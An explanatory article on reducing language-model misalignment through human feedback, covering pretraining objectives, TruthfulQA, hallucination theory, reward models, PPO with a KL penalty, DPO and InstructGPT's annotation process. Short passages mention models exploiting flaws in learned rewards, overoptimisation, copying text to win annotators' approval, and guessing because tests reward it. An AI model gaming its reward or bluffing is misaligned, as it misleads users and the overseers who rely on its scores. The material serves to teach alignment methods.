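# Human feedback and mass annotation as ways of reducing misalignment in language models

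## Why is the most likely text often not a sensible answer?

Human feedback means people's judgements of an AI model's output, such as which of two answers is better, whether a claim is true, or what a good answer would have said. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pay large numbers of annotators to write, compare, rate and correct answers, then train their language models on the results, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They do this to reduce misalignment, which is any difference between how a model behaves and what the people who use or oversee it intend. Much of this misalignment comes from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns only to predict text.

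### Tokens, pretraining and base models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, sometimes whole words but often fragments. A model can receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds the name contains, it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The paper identifies tokens as one obstacle, because the model's input does not spell out the name letter by letter.

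Given some text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a computer picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the model also gives a probability to every possible sentence or page. The text a user supplies at the start is called the prompt.

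The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A model with only this training is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, and training on human judgements is one form of it.

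### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining scores each prediction by its log loss, also known as cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. If a continuation x follows a prompt with frequency p(x), and the model gives it probability q(x), the expected loss is

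L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x).

The model's expected cross-entropy loss is the sum of the entropy of p, the distribution of the text, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q, the model's distribution, from p. The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its loss by reproducing the frequencies of the training text.

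An invented example shows what follows from that. Suppose the words "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" occur many times in the training text. In 60% of cases the page continues with more requests of the same kind, as a list of classroom exercises would. In 30% an encyclopedia-style account follows, and in the remaining 10% a simple answer that a child could understand. Here are three possible predictors, with figures as invented as the shares:

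| Predictor | More requests | Encyclopedia style | Simple answer | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the shares | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Backs the commonest | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.85 |
| Favours the simple answer | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.71 |

Of the three predictors, the one a user would choose has the worst score, with about three times the loss of the one that copies. Backing the most common continuation also gives a high loss, because the model is penalized heavily in the 40% of cases where the page continues differently. A perfect predictor therefore gives the simple answer one time in ten.

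The most likely text is statistically rational because it follows the probabilities of the training text, so it is right by log loss, the measure used to train the base model. A sensible answer is one that people, given time to think, would judge to meet what the user asked and meant, which log loss does not measure.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a real case close to the example. When GPT-3 was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it continued with more requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. That is quite a reasonable guess about the rest of a web page, and OpenAI attributes GPT-3's unhelpful outputs in part to its training, which was to predict the next word of internet text.

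### Popular mistakes

People make errors in what they write, and a model that predicts their text faithfully reproduces those errors too. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test for this problem, *TruthfulQA*, and distinguish two causes of false answers. The first is poor learning. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better predictor would make fewer such mistakes. The second is that the false answer has a high probability in the training text. They call such answers imitative falsehoods, and a better predictor should give more of them.

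TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack or what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Answers are judged on literal truth, and "I don't know" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a human participant with internet access reached 94%. The model gave answers that were both true and informative to 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the human.

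Larger models were less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

GPT-3's low score is partly a result of how the questions were selected. Lin and colleagues tested many of their draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, a filter that produced 437 of the 817 questions. But this selection does not easily explain why larger models did worse in another model family. The wording of the questions does not easily explain it either, because larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax and no misconception behind them. The imitation account fits both the decline with size and the improvement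 on control questions.

Those scores are now out of date. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, from the makers of the test, reported that the strongest model tried, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a new two-choice version. Larger base models no longer seemed to do worse, though it was unclear whether this held when a model had to write its own answer. Base models still scored well below fine-tuned chat models of similar general ability.

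More recent scores should be compared with care. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) lists TruthfulQA scores from 73.41 for Qwen3-32B to 81.88 for Qwen3-235B, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 79.68. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses another scoring method and gives accuracies of only 0.59 to 0.67 for five models, including the older DeepSeek-V3. Even multiple-choice scoring varies. One method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each full answer, while another shows the model all the options and asks for a letter. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) used the second method and cautioned against equating its results with published scores from the first. None of these figures can be compared with the 58% from 2021 to measure progress, although there has almost certainly been a good deal.

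### Why not take the single most probable text?

In the moon-landing example, always outputting the most probable continuation would be worse than choosing at random from the mixture, because the user would get more requests every time. With longer texts the result is stranger.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, because heads is more likely on each toss. But the probability of that sequence is less than one in a billion billion, and a typical run contains about forty tails. The most probable sequence is therefore unlike a typical one, and something similar is true of language.

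Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, looked for high-probability text from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts and extends each one. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, a search that kept 32 partial texts ended up repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. With 64 or more, it produced no text.

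Holtzman and colleagues measured the probability of a phrase as it was repeated and found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable. In human writing, by contrast, the probability jumps up and down from word to word, because writers keep using words that a predictor would not have ranked first.

Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities should avoid this, and for a perfect predictor it would reproduce the variety of the training text. But GPT-2 was far from perfect, and with this method the same unicorn opening led to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a garbled interview. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability. The model eventually draws one of them and must then continue from nonsense. Their remedy,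 nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. It brought the output much closer to human text. But text that resembles a human web page may still fail to answer the question, as the list of requests for six-year-olds did.

Later work attributes some of the repetition to the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. They greatly reduced repetition in the output by making the model attend less to repeated words during training. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a study of small models that transcribe documents, still treats such loops as a problem with no single cause and no direct fix. Holtzman and colleagues noted that repetition is less of a problem in tasks such as translation, where the input determines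 most of the output. Open questions and open-ended writing leave far more room for repetition.

### Facts that have no pattern

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that a language model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors and it learned that text very well. They use the usual term, hallucination, for a plausible falsehood from a model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

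With enough text, a model stops making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If the training text is full of sentences that give people's birthdays, a good predictor must predict a date after the words "her birthday is". When it has no information about the person, it can only spread its probability over the calendar, so whichever date it produces is almost certainly wrong. Always saying "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would be a bad prediction of text in which a date usually follows.

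To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier. Take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and call it an error otherwise. Then try this rule on a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half random errors. They prove that

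error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model gives and the frequencies in the text. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the log loss when one rescales the model's probabilities for the statements it rates as valid. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so successful pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that its GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

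Alan Turing devised a way to judge how much a sample has missed, which also gives an estimate of how many facts a base model must get wrong. If a naturalist catches a hundred butterflies and twenty of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

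That figure is rounded. The full theorem subtracts a small term for the number of wrong answers, the calibration error δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed 20% becomes about 18% for a hundred million examples and about 8% for one million. The theorem also assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, which is closer to true of birthdays than of most things people ask about. But real training text contains errors, which should raise the rate.

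The result applies to base models and does not mean that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

### Tests that reward a guess

Fine-tuning should then teach a model to admit ignorance, but it only partly does. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

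OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if one point is deducted for each wrong answer, the newer model scores higher, with −4 per hundred questions compared with −51.

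Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

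The mathematics of the incentive is trivial, as they say themselves. It is harder to tell whether the incentive explains why fine-tuned models still hallucinate, because that depends on how strongly test scores influence developers' choices, and the paper argues for this link without measuring it. The claim has since become more prominent. In May 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), whose title now refers to the tests.

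### A misaligned objective

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They therefore called the language modeling objective "misaligned". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, made the same contrast in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), calling next-word prediction "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform". On this view, a base model that answers a request with more requests is doing what it was trained to do, and more of the same training will not necessarily help.

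A base model can still give sensible answers, because its probabilities depend on the prompt. If the question about the moon follows several other children's questions, each with a short, plain reply, the model is more likely to continue with a reply of the same kind. The 10% in the invented example might rise to 85% without any change to the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise computer code and answer questions about it, though it needed more careful prompting and did not usually follow instructions for these tasks. OpenAI described its fine-tuning, which took less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. A good part of the gap is therefore in what a base model does by default.

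Prompting closes only part of this gap. When Lin and colleagues varied GPT-3's prompt on TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers changed considerably, but the share that were both true and informative did not. The better prompts seem mostly to have made GPT-3 give definite answers less often. That is an improvement, but a user who asked about the mirror would still not have learned the answer.

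## How are human judgements turned into training?

Further training changes what a model does by default, whereas a better prompt changes only one reply. To train a model towards sensible answers, developers need a score that is higher for better answers, which log loss does not provide. People can judge answers, but they are slow. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human judgements to produce InstructGPT, and the last stage of training alone needed scores for about 256,000 answers. They had people judge a smaller number and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score the rest. This approach came from work on simulated robots.

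### From robots to summaries

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. This works best when someone can write a rule for calculating the reward, such as counting the points in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues looked for a way to use reinforcement learning for tasks like scrambling an egg, where nobody can write such a rule.

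The test cases were simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the system fitted a reward function to their choices so far, trained the robot or player to maximise it, and sent them new clips. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. It is hard to write a reward for a backflip by hand, or to demonstrate one for a body unlike a person's, but people can easily recognise a good one. The follow-up *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined recordings of human play, available from the start, with comparisons collected during training.

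*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Annotators saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. When the goal was a positive, happy continuation, annotators preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model 88% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. The team had also collected judgements continuously during training, so they often noticed a drop in quality only after a training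 run had finished, and they recommended collecting them in batches instead.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed that advice. They sent annotators large batches of paired summaries of Reddit posts, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and collected 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written originals 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the originals, 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the feedback models' longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores against the originals by about five points.

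### InstructGPT's three steps

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might type. They took prompts from customers of OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers use the company's models, and had annotators write others.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by annotators | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
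| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | No judgements |

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate the demonstrations. Annotators wrote most of the prompts for these demonstrations themselves because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The demonstrations were often very short, and half of those for annotator-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. The 12,725 prompts contain fewer than 12,725 separate tasks, because the team made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different sets of examples to it.

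This step uses the same log loss as pretraining, applied to the annotators' answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the data 16 times over. After the first pass, its log loss on demonstrations outside the training set got worse, but further passes improved annotators' ratings of its answers. So even with well-chosen text, a model's answers can improve while its predictions get worse.

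The second step trains the reward model on rankings. If an annotator ranks K answers to a prompt, the ranking contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, less the ties, which the team dropped. Ranking produces many comparisons with little reading, since the annotator reads each answer once, but the comparisons in a ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together solved the problem.

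In the third step, the fine-tuned model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 256,000 answers came to about eight per prompt. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the second and third steps. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

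### Turning choices into scores

An annotator says only that answer A is better than answer B, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P is a probability, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

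The formula also follows from a simple model of how people choose. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace it to the study of discrete choice, which researchers have applied to topics such as how people choose urban transport. In this model, an annotator perceives each answer's true score plus some random error and picks the answer that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the probability of picking each answer is exactly what the Bradley-Terry formula gives.

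This picture treats disagreement between annotators as random error around a single set of scores. It cannot represent circular preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can fit their choices. It also predicts that annotators stop making mistakes when one answer is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people slip at a steady rate however easy the choice, so they assumed that 10% of responses were random.

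In the invented example where GPT-3 must explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the list of further requests might get a reward of 0, the encyclopedia-style account 1 and the simple answer 3. These rewards predict that annotators would choose the simple answer over the encyclopedia-style account 88% of the time and over the list of requests 95% of the time. Rewards of 10, 11 and 13 would predict the same choices, because only the differences between rewards affect the prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the rewards so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0.

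Nobody assigns these rewards by hand. The reward model is itself a language model, but with a final layer that outputs a single number in place of the probabilities of the next token. Developers train it to minimise

loss(θ) = −E[ln σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))].

In this formula x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the annotator preferred ("w" for winner) and y_l is the one that lost. The reward model's parameters are θ, the score it gives to answer y is r_θ(x, y), and E is the average over the comparisons in the data. InstructGPT's version first averages over the pairs in each ranking. This is log loss again, now applied to predicting a person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. When annotators choose the simple answer 88% of the time, the average loss is lowest if that answer scores 2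 points higher, because a wider gap would add more loss on the remaining 12% than it removed on the rest.

Liu, Shi and Sun show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that, for a given pair of answers, the information in a comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that one answer wins. That product is 0.25 when either answer is equally likely to win, about 0.10 when P is 88% and 0.01 when P is 99%, so paying people for comparisons with a nearly certain result is mostly a waste. In practice, informative pairs are harder to choose. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

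InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and was used to train policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model being trained. Larger reward models could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable. In a test with five groups of annotators, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted the choices of the fifth with 69.6% accuracy. This is close to the rate at which annotators agreed with one another, about 73%.

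### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

A model trained only to raise this score would move towards text unlike anything the annotators had compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues noted that maximising even a fairly good measure of positive sentiment without any constraint would produce incoherent text. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. In InstructGPT the full objective was to maximise

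E[r_θ(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(z)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained gives to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it. InstructGPT's starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The first average is over prompts and the answers the model being trained writes. The second is over passages z from the pretraining text. The numbers β and γ set how much each part counts, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 and 27.8, respectively.

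The middle part is the KL penalty. If the model now gives an answer ten times its original probability, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The penalty is negative for an answer that has become less likely, but its average over all the model's answers is β times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, which is never negative. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model learned from. In the story-writing task of Ziegler and colleagues, annotators judged only the style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

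The last part of the objective rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on several public tests of language ability. They mixed in eight pretraining examples for every answer scored in reinforcement learning.

Maximising this objective takes a special algorithm because the model draws whole tokens at random before its answer is scored, and nobody can differentiate through that draw. In pretraining, by contrast, calculus can be used to work out directly how a small change in each parameter affects the loss. The standard choice has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. In each round of training, InstructGPT wrote 512 answers and the reward model scored them. Another network, the value function, estimated what score to expect. PPO then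 raised the probability of the tokens in answers that beat the estimate and lowered it in answers that fell short.

The estimate is valid only near the current model, so PPO keeps each round's change small. In InstructGPT, once a token's probability had moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the answer, moving it further in the same direction brought no extra gain. The whole stage took about 500 such rounds. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it runs the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value function, and the model in training must keep writing new answers as it changes.

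### The best possible outcome

If one leaves out the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their results:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The star marks the best possible model. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. The products are then divided by their sum, Z(x), so that they add up to 1.

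The moon-landing shares were 60%, 30% and 10%. If β is 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 give multipliers of 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying the shares by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 2.01, which add up to 3.42, so the new shares are about 18%, 24% and 59%. Halving β squares the multipliers and gives shares of about 1%, 5% and 93%. The next table compares these outcomes with doing nothing and with giving the simple answer every time. Its last two columns show the average reward minus the penalty, which training is designed to maximise.

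| Model | More requests | Encyclopedia style | Simple answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Net, β = 1 | Net, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best for β = 1 | 18% | 24% | 59% | 2.00 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.61 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 93% | 2.86 | 1.95 | 0.91 | 1.88 |
| Always simple | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 1.85 |

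Always giving the simple answer earns the highest reward, but with β = 1 the penalty cancels most of the gain. The mixture does better because under it all three answers have the same net value, 1.23, so shifting probability between them gains nothing.

The feedback has reweighted three answers that the base model could already give, and β has determined how much their weights changed. This reweighting makes prediction worse, raising the expected log loss on this prompt from 0.90 to 1.53 when β = 1.

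Training most easily brings out behaviour the base model already shows now and then. The formula alone would allow much larger changes. It rules out only answers with a starting probability of zero, and language models give almost any text some tiny probability. To become as likely as an answer that started out a billion times more likely, an answer needs a reward advantage of 20.7β, which is 20.7 with β = 1 but only 0.41 with InstructGPT's β of 0.02. In practice, PPO can only reinforce an answer that the model has written, and a one-in-a-billion answer will almost certainly not turn up among 256,000. Training may still reach such an answer in steps, through answers that lie in between.

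The formula describes a fully optimised model, and real training probably stops well before that point. With β = 0.02, a one-point reward advantage would multiply an answer's relative odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, which would leave hardly any variety. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained models with the exact solution and found a significant gap after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of it. How far a model moves therefore depends on the amount of training as well as on β. If the reward model overrates a bad answer, the same multiplication makes that answer more common, which is how overoptimisation begins.

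### Why compare as well as demonstrate?

Good demonstrations are hard to write, which is one reason not to just collect more of them and stop after supervised fine-tuning, though that would be simpler. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, particularly for qualities such as tone or creativity, where no single answer is correct.

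Imitation also has weaknesses that more demonstrations would not fix. Stiennon and colleagues observe that log loss does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. It penalises a model for choosing a different synonym from the annotator's, just as it does for inventing a fact. The model must also spread its probability over all the demonstrations, including the careless ones. During supervised fine-tuning, it only continues text that a person wrote. When it later writes alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which the demonstrations did not contain. In comparisons, annotators judge the model's own answers, so their judgements can penalise the mistakes it makes.

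Comparisons can also train a model to perform a task better than its annotators can. An annotator who writes mediocre summaries may still be good at judging them. The 61% preference for the small summarising model over the human originals supports this, although those originals were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts and not a very high standard.

One reason to ask people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained marks. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores would have been.

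Demonstrations are still useful because reinforcement learning multiplies the probabilities it starts from. If supervised fine-tuning has already moved the moon-landing shares to 10%, 40% and 50%, the best outcome with the same rewards and β = 1 is about 1%, 10% and 89%. Starting from the base model, the simple answer reached only 59%. Annotators' comparisons are also more informative when the model already answers questions most of the time, because a choice between two lists of further requests reveals little.

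### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs several networks and a good deal of tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it, which people usually call DPO. They started from the formula for the best possible model and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

If a model is the best possible one for some reward, its probabilities therefore determine that reward, up to the term with Z. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. In the moon-landing example, the simple answer went from 10% to 58.7%, a log-ratio of 1.77, and the encyclopedic one went from 30% to 23.8%, a log-ratio of −0.23. The log-ratios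 differ by 2, as the rewards did.

Rafailov and colleagues put this expression in place of the score in the reward model's loss:

loss = −E[ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)))].

DPO's loss depends only on probabilities that a language model can supply. Training runs through the comparisons and adjusts the model directly, much as in supervised fine-tuning, without a separate reward model, a value function or newly generated answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model has the two in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summaries and single replies in a dialogue.

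DPO is simpler, but it can learn only from prompts that come with comparisons. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,144 prompts that no annotator had judged, because its reward model could score any answer to any prompt. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by an earlier model, so new habits the model picks up during training are not scored. Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh feedback during training kept their system from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. A developer can collect new comparisons and run DPO again, but that makes the process less simple.

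Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The freed probability may go to answers that nobody has compared.

If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, PPO and DPO have the same optimal model in theory, but they may differ in how closely they approach it with limited data. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that a separate reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions are wrong. They find DPO most attractive when the language model is flexible enough to represent people's preferences by itself. Both methods assume that a single score for each answer explains people's choices. Liu and colleagues describe a more general approach by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2024),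 which uses the probability that one answer is preferred to another and needs no underlying score.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues still present supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as the typical sequence for training modern language models, and Zeng and colleagues call the same sequence standard. DPO is now an established alternative. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

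These works are better evidence of what researchers teach than of what the largest companies use. Liu and colleagues call PPO the dominant method of early large-scale systems and still an important baseline in open-source work, but their example is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. This is weak evidence of which algorithm trained a leading model of 2026.

The score no longer has to be based on human judgements. Liu and colleagues list AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers, and verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as a known answer to a mathematical problem, among the recent extensions of RLHF. Both are easy to use with the existing reinforcement learning step, which only needs a number for each answer, whether it comes from a model of annotators' choices or from a unit test.

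## Who gives the feedback, and how is the work organised?

When the score comes from people, companies organise the work in stages. They collect prompts, recruit and test annotators, write guidelines on what counts as a good answer, show annotators the answers to judge, then check the judgements and discard some. The remaining judgements become the reward model's training data, so a mistake at any stage can end up in the finished model.

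Companies publish little about how they collect human feedback. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the method. He writes that no open model yet comes with all its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT is still one of the fullest public accounts. The best evidence of OpenAI's current practice is a set of leaked documents that the news site 404 Media reported on in September 2026.

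### Forty contractors for InstructGPT

The customer prompts used for InstructGPT came from people trying out earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing models. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI alerted them that it could use their prompts for training. Ouyang and colleagues left out prompts from customers' live products, where informed consent was harder to get. They also removed prompts with the same long opening, took at most about 200 from any one organisation, and dropped training prompts that contained personal information.

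Annotators wrote three kinds of prompts: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples each, and prompts that matched uses people had described when applying to join the API's waiting list.

Only about 18% of the customers' prompts asked for classification or answers to questions, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues gave a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal as one typical example.

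OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the answers. It recruited them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells annotated data. Candidates took a screening test in which they marked which texts were sensitive, or likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with 6 as the rough pass mark.

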